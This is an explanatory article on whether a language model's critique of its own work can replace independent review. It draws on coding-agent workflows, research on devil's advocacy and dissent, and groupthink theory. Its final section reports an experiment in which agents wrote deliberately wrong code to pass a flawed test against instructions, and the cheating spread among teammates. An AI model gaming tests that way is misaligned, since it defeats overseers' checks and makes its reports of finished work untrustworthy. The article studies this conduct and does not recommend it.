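# Can an AI model's critique of its own work replace independent oversight?

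## Self-critique, separate critics and independent oversight

Self-critique, in artificial intelligence, is a model's search for faults in its own output. A user asks a language model for an essay, a proof or software, then asks the same model what is wrong with it and usually has the model revise the result. This requires no second system and no human reviewer's time, and makers of coding tools now build it into their products. Independent oversight, a much older practice, is review by a party that does not share the author's interests, commitment to the work or gaps in knowledge, and whose verdict the author cannot overrule. A separate critic model falls between the two. It reviews the author's output but has different weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Whether self-critique can replace a separate critic or a human reviewer depends on what those reviewers contribute,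 most of which can be shown with a single software patch.

### One patch, four ways to check it

Suppose a company's invoices show the wrong date for some overseas customers, and an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run programs and edit code by itself, to fix this. The agent writes a patch that converts every stored timestamp from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to the customer's time zone. The tests pass. The agent then reviews its patch, reports no problems and recommends merging it into the company's main code. But records from before 2019 are already in local time, so old invoices that used to show the right date now show a wrong one.

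The invoice example is invented, but it follows a real workflow. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built about a million lines of software with the company's coding agent, Codex, and wrote none by hand. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats the cycle until every agent reviewer approves. Humans may review a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review before merging) but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own.

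The quickest way to check the invoice patch is to ask the model in the same conversation. A language model produces each new word from the text that precedes it, so when it rereads its work, the input to the review includes the whole conversation, including its own earlier statement that the database stores UTC. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "same turn" review, where the model writes the patch and the verdict in one response, from a "previous turn" review, where the user asks for the verdict afterwards.

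Alternatively, the engineer can open a fresh context, a new session in which the same model is given the patch but not the conversation that produced it. Without the remark about UTC, the critic might well flag the assumption as unsupported. It might also make the same assumption again, because it is the same model and storing UTC is the usual convention.

A different model was trained on other data, or on similar data in another way, so it may be more or less likely to flag an unverified assumption about time zones. But if no file mentions the 2019 change, it can only flag the assumption as possibly wrong.

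An engineer who worked on the database in 2019 has knowledge that the agent lacks. Lopopolo points out that Codex can't access information in chat threads, shared documents or people's heads until somebody writes it into the project's files. The advantage is specific to this engineer, and a colleague who joined last month would probably pass the patch too.

### The parts of independence

These arrangements differ in several respects at once, so "independent" can mean several things. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence when models review models. A review has context independence if the critic has no access to the conversation that generated the work, temporal independence if it happens in one pass with no memory of earlier reviews, structural independence if the critic is not subordinate to the author, and model independence if the critic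 is a different model. Song adds "information restriction", where the critic gets the work without the original request. Including human reviewers in the comparison means considering interests and authority as well, and it helps to divide independence into five parts: no commitment to the work, different knowledge, different information, different interests, and the power to reject.

Commitment is whatever biases a critic toward concluding that the work is good. In a person, it may be pride or effort already spent. A model has a counterpart, whether or not it feels pride, because the transcript of its work contains its own reasons for thinking the patch is correct. A fresh context removes the transcript but not any preference for the patch's style that comes from the model's weights.

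Knowledge and information are easy to run together. Knowledge is what the critic brings, and information is what somebody shows it. Two sessions of one model have the same knowledge however different their prompts, while two different models may receive identical information. The distinction matters because a fresh context usually gives the critic less information than the author had. A critic that sees only the invoice patch can check whether the code is coherent, but not whether it does what the customer asked for. Information can also come from outside all the reviewers. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, separate "intrinsic" correction, in which a model has only its own feedback to go on, from correction with external information such as the result of running the code. Had a test included an invoice from 2015, the agent could have caught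 its mistake without any reviewer. (Kamoi and colleagues use "self-correction" broadly, for any process in which language models revise a model's response while in use, and call it "cross-model" when another model gives the feedback. Self-critique is narrower: it is the fault-finding step, done by the author.)

Interests are the hardest part to carry over from people to models. A human author may want credit for a finished patch or may want to stop work early. For a model, the nearest equivalent is whatever its training rewarded. If training rewarded tasks that look complete, a copy of the model in a fresh context has the same tendency to call tasks complete. A rival company's model could have it too, because its developers wanted much the same behavior. Human reviewers are not necessarily more impartial. Lopopolo's team had weeks to ship its product, and a deadline gives an engineer reasons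 to approve a patch without careful review.

A reviewer's power to reject work depends on the workflow, not on who the reviewer is. A separate session of the model that wrote the code has this power if the software blocks merging without that session's approval. A senior engineer whose comments are optional reading does not. In Lopopolo's account, the agent reviewers have a kind of veto because Codex keeps revising until they approve, although Codex also requests those reviews and writes the replies to them. A model that critiques its work in the same conversation that produced it cannot have this power, because it would have to accept its own rejection.

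| | Same conversation | Same model, fresh context | Different model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment to the work | No | Largely | Yes | Yes, unless the person commissioned or steered it |
| Different knowledge | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Different information | Only from tests and tools | Usually less than the author had, plus tests and tools | Usually less than the author had, plus tests and tools | Often, including what nobody wrote down |
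| Different interests | No | No | Uncertain | Depends on who employs the reviewer, and how |
| Power to reject | No | If the workflow grants it | If the workflow grants it | If the workflow grants it |

### Recall, precision and the test of substitution

Recall and precision measure how well a critic does. Recall is the share of real errors it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. Suppose a patch contains 10 real errors, and a critic files 8 reports, of which 6 are right. It missed four errors, so its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Two of its reports were false alarms, so its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Both measures are needed because a critic could get perfect recall by objecting to every line, which would be useless, or perfect precision by reporting a single obvious bug, which would be nearly useless.

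These figures are realistic. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the AI reviewer of GitHub, the site where much of the world's open-source software is developed. In the reviewer's middle setting, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, and GitHub estimated that it caught 61% of the issues present. The most thorough setting caught 67%, with somewhat lower precision, at a median cost of $7.90 per review instead of $1.18.

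Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to know how many errors there were. Experimenters often get around this by planting errors themselves. Song, for instance, used 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. This gives an exact total, but planted errors do not come from the author's own beliefs. A model that finds a planted sign error in its code may still be unable to find the error it made because it was wrong about UTC.

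Self-critique can substitute for independent review if it catches the errors an independent reviewer would catch, including those the author cannot see, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The relevant measure is the share of the reviewer's findings that the self-critic also finds. This share can be low even when both have the same recall, meaning that they find the same fraction of all the errors. For example, if a piece of work contains ten errors, and the reviewer finds errors 1 to 6 while the self-critic finds errors 5 to 10, both have a recall of 60%, but the self-critic has caught only two of the reviewer's six.

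Although the bug counts balance, the four lost errors may have a common cause. If they all come from the author's mistaken assumption, the self-critic will keep missing the same kind of error in later patches, and repeating the critique won't reveal it. The tolerable rate of false alarms varies more with the setting. A person loses a few minutes to a false alarm, but an agent that acts on its own false alarms can break working code.

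Self-critique has to meet a much higher standard to replace independent oversight than to be useful. GitHub's Copilot coding agent now runs an automated review on its own changes before it opens a pull request. In one session GitHub describes, the agent found that its code for joining pieces of text was needlessly complicated and simplified it, which was useful because it left a human reviewer with one less problem to raise. Kamoi and colleagues show that even usefulness has to be tested carefully. They ask whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result is better than other methods would have produced. The first answer has to be the model's best because almost any revision will look good next to a carelessly prompted one. Even a yes to all three questions wouldn't show that self-critique can replace oversight,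 since the invoice patch could improve in five places and still misdate the old records.

Self-critique can therefore add to human review or replace much of it. GitHub's agent reviews its own work and then asks for a human review. On Lopopolo's team, self-critique and reviews by other agents take over much of the work. Lopopolo defends the light checks before merging because, when agents produce changes far faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes come slowly. His argument depends on how much harm a missed error does, so it can be right even if the agents' reviews miss many errors.

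### Where the practice came from

Model self-critique began as a way of helping human reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write summaries and to criticize summaries, including their own. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown eight model-written criticisms. They found flaws that somebody had deliberately hidden 45% of the time with the criticisms, compared with 27% without them. The researchers expected a model to be able to catch its own mistakes because recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. Since the same network learned both tasks, they also expected any information it had about a mistake when writing to be available when it criticized the summary. By the same reasoning, it had no additional information when criticizing. Its criticisms were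 also substantially less helpful than those written by people.

Six months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-critique at Anthropic in place of human labels for harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When instructed in the same conversation to identify what is harmful in its last response, the model answers that this would invade the neighbor's privacy. When then asked for a rewrite, it advises against the whole idea. The researchers could repeat this cycle with different principles, drawn at random from a short list written by people, before training a model on the final answers. The paper's stated long-term goal was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it. Wider use of AI supervisors, according to the paper, would require that their ability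 keep pace with that of the models they supervise and that they stay aligned with the goals people intended.

### How often agents review their own work

Public records give a lower bound on how often AI products review AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents, in data that run to April 2026, and detected an AI review on 8.8% of them. The reviewer was the same product as the author on 208,145 pull requests, about 7% of the total, and a different product on 45,269; some had both kinds of review. Same-product reviews rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. Their share of AI reviews varies a good deal between tools. Copilot reviewed about 96% of the Copilot pull requests that had any AI review, whereas other products did nearly all the AI reviewing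 of Anthropic's Claude Code.

The 7% figure misses some self-critique and may include reviews that are not self-critique. It leaves out every review done before a pull request is opened, which is when Codex and Copilot's agent review their own work. It may also include reviews by a different model from the one that wrote the code, because one product can use several models. Copilot's users can choose which model writes the code, and according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), the middle setting now uses three reviewer models and another to combine their findings. A Copilot review of Copilot's code may therefore be self-critique, separate critique or a mixture. Such reviews have probably become more common since the count ended, because in August GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. Copilot already accounted for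 more than one in five of all code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

Human review of agents' work is more limited than the term "oversight" suggests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Some of these were still read, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 31% by both AI and people, and 10% only by people. Some of the human comments were not evaluations. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.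 The remaining comments included brief remarks such as "thanks". For most of these agent-written changes, then, the realistic alternative to self-critique was no recorded review.

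## Assigned devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

A model told to attack its own answer is much like a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against a proposal regardless of their own beliefs. The Catholic Church made such criticism a formal part of choosing saints in 1587, according to *How to Make the Best Decisions*, an essay by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in Spirituality & Health. The devil's advocate argued against each candidate, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard instead from the writer Christopher Hitchens, a sincere critic who had called her a fraud.

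The psychologist Irving Janis recommended devil's advocates to protect against groupthink, in which a group pushes too hard for agreement. Management researchers have studied organized disagreement for more than 50 years, and their experiments mostly compare an appointed critic with no critic. Social psychologists have also compared appointed critics with people who really disagree.

### How the procedures work

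Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a second factory. In what management researchers call the expert approach, staff experts analyze the market and write a proposal, and the managers base their decision on it, with nobody assigned to object. Many experiments use this approach as their baseline, including the one in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*.

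Devil's advocacy adds an appointed critic, who searches the planner's factory proposal for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. *Dialectical Approach*, a university handbook entry, describes a version in which the critic either writes a report or confronts the planner at a meeting while the decision makers watch. The critic might point out that the sales forecast depends on one unusually good year, but doesn't have to suggest what the company should do instead.

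In dialectical inquiry, the critics have to propose an alternative. If one subgroup recommends the factory because it expects demand to grow, another assumes that demand will fall and works out a complete rival plan, such as renting space for two years. The subgroups then debate their assumptions and recommendations. The management researcher Richard Cosier called this need for an alternative the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and suggested that groups might get the same benefits without it. Prompting a model with "What is wrong with this answer?" is equivalent to devil's advocacy, while "assume the opposite and write the best answer you can" is equivalent to dialectical inquiry.

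Some experiments use consensus groups as the baseline. Their members exchange ideas freely, look for common ground and settle on a solution everybody can accept. This baseline is harder to beat than the expert approach, because members can already raise objections during the discussion.

### The case for appointing a critic

In a 1990 meta-analysis that is a standard reference for the benefits of devil's advocacy, Charles Schwenk found that it led to better decisions than the expert approach, but was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk later gave groups a business case to solve in an experiment reported in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995). Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

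Appointed critics have also done well against ordinary discussion. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had judges rate the assumptions and plans of groups that used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, and both conflict methods beat consensus. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same with fast-rising middle managers, and found no difference between the two conflict methods. Managers in the conflict groups reported more rethinking of their own assumptions but were less willing to accept their group's decision. Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, a classroom exercise based on the 1986 procedures, gives the usual explanation for this reluctance, which is that arguments over issues tend to cause personal friction, and the friction weakens people's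 commitment to the result.

Other experiments found no advantage. Robertson (2002), in *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects*, found no significant difference between the two conflict methods and unstructured discussion in decision quality, conflict or commitment. However, the 72 students formed only 12 groups, four per method, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* found that dialectical inquiry was no more effective than a constructive form of consensus when groups worked over computer networks.

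Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation instead of a written case. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than the other groups, and participants liked the method better than consensus, contrary to the 1986 result. Chanin and Simko treat the higher investment as a sign of long-term planning, although a company can also invest too much. They fairly criticize the earlier work because its scores depended on judges' opinions of plans that nobody carried out.

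Whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better seems to depend on who is studying it and where. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found that groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to write their plans. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and concluded that experiments favor devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organizations favor dialectical inquiry. One reason may be that leaders take part in the organizational studies but not in the experiments. The evidence that organized criticism works better than leaving a proposal unchallenged is more consistent than the evidence that one method beats the other.

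Even when these methods improve decisions, the disagreement may not be the reason. Groups that use them also follow a set procedure in which they state their assumptions, present a plan, hear a response and return to the plan. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that this structure could explain the better decisions. Similarly, if a model's answer improves after a round of self-critique, the improvement may come from a second pass over the problem, and a plain instruction to check each step might have worked as well.

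### The same arguments from sincere and assigned critics

Nemeth had long doubted that an appointed critic could do what a sincere one does. In 1998, she and three graduate students at Berkeley began her first experiment on the question. They kept the arguments constant and varied only what listeners knew about the person making them.

Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight ranges from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier trials that everybody would start low, and they all started below $150,000. The messages each participant received were preprogrammed. On the first ballot, two of the other members appeared to agree with the participant. Depending on the condition, the remaining member, person B, also agreed, argued sincerely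 for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted which side each favored. Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most original thoughts and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held, so an exercise meant to make them question their view had apparently helped them defend it. The study could not show whether balanced thinking led to more accurate answers, because there is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering.

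Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more convincing advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from the same script in all four conditions. In one condition she was an authentic dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and the participants either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her assigned position, or knew that she believed it. Afterwards, the participants listed as many solutions as they could.

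Only authentic dissent led people to produce more solutions, and it also led to more creative ones, by a measure that combined quantity and quality. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure. Participants knew that one of these advocates believed her assigned position, and they read the same words from her as from the authentic dissenter. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play a part, which was enough to remove the benefit.

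In her essay in Spirituality & Health, Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy does not stimulate the kind of thinking that leads to good decisions. This goes further than her experiments do. She gave every critic the same script, so nobody searched a proposal for faults. This let her measure how listeners respond to sincerity, but not what different critics would have found. In the management experiments, an appointed critic reads a particular plan and may find a real flaw, which the group can then fix even though everyone knows the critic was assigned to look for it.

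### Disagreement in working groups

Sincere dissent also did better than an appointed advocate when people could speak freely. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations. They formed three-person groups whose members either all favored the same option or split two against one, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. They measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favored option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

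This experiment supports Nemeth's practical conclusion with different people and a different outcome, but it does not repeat her test. Its dissenters had no script, so they may have raised better points or argued harder. The researchers identified confidence as an important link between dissent and information search, which suggests that disagreement works partly by making people less sure they are right.

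An appointed critic may also be more useful where real disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two options, then joined groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. In some groups, one member acted as devil's advocate. Escalation over a series of decisions fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. The procedure may have made it easier for people with doubts to voice them, though the reported result doesn't establish this. Less escalation also isn't always better, since persisting with a losing investment can sometimes be rational.

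The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues is more useful for judging accuracy, because its task had a right answer. It used a hidden profile, a problem in which a group's members together have enough information to find the best option, but each member's share makes a worse option look better. Each group acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a long-distance pilot job. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the other three each had four strengths and six weaknesses.

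Each member's sheet listed all four strengths of each weaker candidate but only two of its six weaknesses. For Candidate C, it listed all three weaknesses but only three of the seven strengths. C therefore looked like the worst choice to each member, and they could tell it was the best only by combining what they knew. In preliminary tests, 62 of 71 people who saw all the information chose C, compared with 9 of 83 who saw one member's sheet.

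The participants studied their sheets, stated a preference and gave the sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups of three according to those preferences, so the disagreements were real. They also included groups whose members had all received the full information.

| Group before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
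| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the right candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the right candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had the full information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, apparently because it kept people talking. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, while unanimous groups talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one unanimous group, the members named their preferred candidate, found that they agreed and stopped without exchanging any facts about the candidates. The success rate was almost the same whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

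Disagreement by itself helped modestly. Almost three quarters of the divided groups still chose the wrong candidate if nobody had started out preferring the right one, and the difference between these groups and the unanimous ones was only just statistically significant. Stasser and Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, had found no benefit from conflict. In their study, 12% of the conflict groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups that received information favoring one option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the older design, which tried to create disagreement by distributing information and did not always succeed. Their own 62% figure also warrants some caution, because the experimenters could not choose who would prefer Candidate C, and people who picked C from a misleading sheet may have been unusual in other ways.

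A devil's advocate can also help with a hidden profile. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. The researchers cautioned that the benefit might be smaller when the information pointed more strongly to the wrong answer.

Taken together, these experiments indicate that an assigned critic is more effective than no critic but less effective than a real dissenter. The comparison with no critic comes mainly from studies in which the critic could examine a plan, and the comparison with a real dissenter mainly from studies of how people think and search for information after hearing an objection. Because the two comparisons come from different kinds of studies, the ranking is more certain than any estimate of the size of the differences.

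### Sincerity and information

A real dissenter may help because listeners take her seriously, or because she knows something they don't. Nemeth's experiments bear on the first reason, since the dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part, because they can't tell how that person's words relate to her beliefs and there is no point in trying to change her mind. An insincere argument can still work if nobody knows it is insincere. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard recalls that she was playing devil's advocate when she persuaded a class to ban the practice on the grounds that conversation depends on sincerity.

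Listeners also have good reason to care whether an objection is sincere, because sincere disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose a company has 100 flawed plans and 100 sound ones, and a colleague who speaks freely objects to 60 of the flawed plans and 10 of the sound ones. If she objects to a plan, the chance that it is flawed is 60 out of 70, or about 86%, before anyone considers her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to all 200 plans, so an objection leaves the chance at 50%, and listeners learn something only if they examine what the advocate said.

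This can't be the whole explanation for Nemeth's results. In one condition, participants knew that the devil's advocate really disagreed with them. They therefore had the same evidence as participants who faced the authentic dissenter, but they produced no more solutions than those who faced the other advocates. If that result is right, asking the advocate to play a part changed how people responded, regardless of what they could infer from the advocate's opinion. However, the result comes from finding no difference between three conditions in one experiment, which is weaker evidence than the gap between those conditions and authentic dissent.

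The pilot-selection experiment is better evidence about information than about sincerity. Sincerity can't explain why some divided groups did better than others, because all their members were giving their real opinions. The divided groups also didn't have more information than the unanimous ones, because every hidden-profile group collectively held the same 40 facts about the candidates. Disagreement helped the members get those facts from each other. When everyone had all the facts from the start, every group chose correctly, and most people could do it alone. So a dissenter helped mainly by bringing out information that some members lacked.

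If that is right, groups should also benefit from knowing who has which information. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites an experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which labeling members as experts helped bring out facts that only one person knew. Business Standard's *Book Extract* similarly recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. It also gives another reason why appointed critics may disappoint, which is that they have little to gain by pressing an unpopular case and often don't press it very hard. Nemeth's script rules out this lack of effort as an explanation for her results, but it could easily contribute to the results of groups that talk freely.

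### What carries over to a model

Most of these experiments did not measure whether a critic finds errors. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured information search, and the management studies mostly rated the quality of plans. The pilot-selection task had a correct answer, but the researchers scored the group's final choice, not the objections that led to it. None of these studies gave critics work with a known number of mistakes and reported what share of the mistakes they found and what share of their objections were correct. The studies can therefore suggest why a self-critic might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will.

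The social effects of sincerity are the least likely to carry over to a model. When a model attacks its answer and then revises it, it is both critic and listener. If it does both in one conversation, the transcript includes the instruction to attack, so the objections are visibly assigned. But Nemeth's explanation depends on how people treat someone who is playing a part, and her experiments give no reason to assume that a model treats assigned objections the same way. A developer can also remove the instruction and give only the objections to a new session, which would be hard to do with a human devil's advocate. And a model's criticism need not cause the friction that made managers less willing to accept their group's decision.

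Nemeth's finding applies more directly to a person who reads the critique. An engineer who asks a coding agent for objections to its patch knows that the agent is objecting on request. Like the participants in the injury case, the engineer may spend the time thinking of reasons the patch is fine. This prediction comes from experiments on people and would need to be tested with model-written criticism. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, which instructs AI models on helping teams gather real disagreement, already tells users not to treat the model as the source of that disagreement, because its contrarian view is "constructed, not authentic".

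The point about evidence applies to a model whatever its psychology. A model prompted to "find what is wrong with this" will tend to object to good and bad answers alike. To the extent that it does, its objection is no evidence of whether the answer is good, just as with the advocate who objected to all 200 plans. A neutral question such as "is this correct?" allows the verdict to vary with the quality of the work, although the verdict is informative only if the model can tell good work from bad. An instruction to attack may still uncover a real fault, but somebody then has to check each objection, which takes time and a method that doesn't depend on the model's word.

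The greater obstacle is that a second session of the same model has the same knowledge as the first. Telling it to disagree doesn't give it different information, which the committee member with a different sheet has. In the invoice example, the useful dissenter was the engineer who remembered that the oldest records were not in UTC. An instruction to argue against the patch can't give the coding agent that memory, and could at most lead it to question its assumption about time zones.

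Questioning the assumption could be enough if the missing fact is available. Divided hidden-profile groups in which every member was wrong still did better than unanimous ones, because they kept discussing and brought out more facts. Similarly, an assigned objection about time zones might lead a coding agent to find the mistake by comparing a few old database records with the invoices customers received. If the agent can't open those records, it can only re-examine the original assumption in a second round of objections.

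## Groupthink in committees and among copies of one model

The devil's advocate was one of several remedies Janis proposed for groupthink. He wanted to know why capable committees approve plans that their own members could have faulted, and he matched his remedies to the causes he found. Some remedies have the group criticize itself and others bring in outsiders, and a developer faces much the same choice with a model.

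### Janis's theory and the Bay of Pigs

Janis defined groupthink as occurring when members' desire for unanimity overrides their motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. It starts with cohesion, when members like one another and value belonging. According to an essay in The Psychologist, Janis considered cohesion necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink also requires structural faults, such as insulation from outside experts, a leader who reveals his preference early, or no methodical way of weighing evidence. Stress and recent failures add to the risk. Under these conditions, members keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, and put pressure on anyone who objects. The group then considers few options, neglects the risks of the one it favors, and makes no fallback plan.

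One of Janis's main cases was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Fidel Castro's forces defeated about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains, some 80 miles away across swamps. In Janis's account, Kennedy let the CIA's representatives dominate the meetings and answer each doubt as it came up. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, opposed the invasion in writing but said little at the meetings, and Robert Kennedy told him privately to stop pressing his objections.

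### Remedies from inside and outside the group

Several of Janis's remedies for groupthink involve only the group's existing members. The leader asks every member to evaluate ideas critically, withholds his own opinion, and misses some of the meetings. Members take turns playing devil's advocate. After a preliminary decision, the group holds a second-chance meeting where members can raise remaining doubts.

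The other remedies involve outsiders. Separate groups work on the same problem, members discuss the plan with trusted people outside the group, and outside experts come to meetings and question what they hear.

A second-chance meeting might have given Schlesinger a chance to voice his doubts, but the group could not have learned anything there about the swamps that nobody present knew. A model's critique of its own work most resembles this meeting. Review by a copy of the model in a fresh context looks more like Janis's separate group, except that the copy has the same knowledge as the original.

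### How well the theory has held up

Researchers have tested groupthink far less than its fame suggests. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) reports fewer than two dozen studies since Janis's 1972 book. Janis worked mostly from known disasters, an approach that misses committees that agree quickly on a good plan.

The evidence that cohesion causes groupthink is weak, even though Janis thought cohesion was essential to it. In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, cohesive groups did no worse than groups of strangers. Contrary to the theory, Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of other groups. This may be because friends find it easier to disagree.

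Directive leadership has firmer support as a cause of groupthink. Flowers's groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when the leader encouraged discussion, and Leana's groups considered fewer solutions when the leader had already stated a preference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined insulation by coding historians' accounts of government decisions. They grouped it with poor leadership and poor procedures as structural faults, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and outside threats did not. Because of this grouping, the result doesn't isolate the effect of insulation.

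Reviewers disagree about how much of the theory survives. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, credited it with "considerable heuristic value", meaning that it has prompted useful research, which is weaker praise than calling it correct. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), found no convincing support for groupthink as a distinct phenomenon, or for the idea that its supposed features lead to bad outcomes. They proposed a more general model of group problem solving with neutral terms, such as "number of alternatives" where Janis had "too few alternatives". Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, tried to rescue the theory by recasting groupthink as members' efforts to protect the group's image. They warned that the usual remedies have pitfalls in such groups. For instance, an appointed critic might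 only make members defend the image harder.

### What could correspond in a model

A model reviewing its own answer has no colleagues to please or place in a group to lose, so Janis's social mechanism does not apply to it. The comparison is still useful because the social part of his theory has the weakest evidence. Insulation and directive leadership depend on how someone sets up the decision, and a developer can create the same conditions for a model. A session is insulated if it has no tests, files or outside information, and a prompt that reveals which answer the user hopes for resembles a leader who speaks first.

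*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines whether structure alone can reproduce group failures by looking for them in agents that have no human psychology. *GILCID*, a framework for measuring groupthink in collectives of language models, reports "human-like groupthink dynamics" that depend on the type of task, the size of the group and the presence of authority. But similar results can have different causes, since people may all give the same answer because they are afraid to disagree, while copies of one model may do so because they are identical.

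### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents influence one another, sometimes enough to make them break explicit rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

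When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. An automated check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to have taken a statement about which code is accepted as permission to cheat. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In Janis's terms, this is closer to a leader announcing a preference than to the influence of a close-knit group. The cheat also gave agents a method, since it was the only passing code they could see.

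In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat, nearly always when they could also see the rejection. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from it. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting it would stop the spread.

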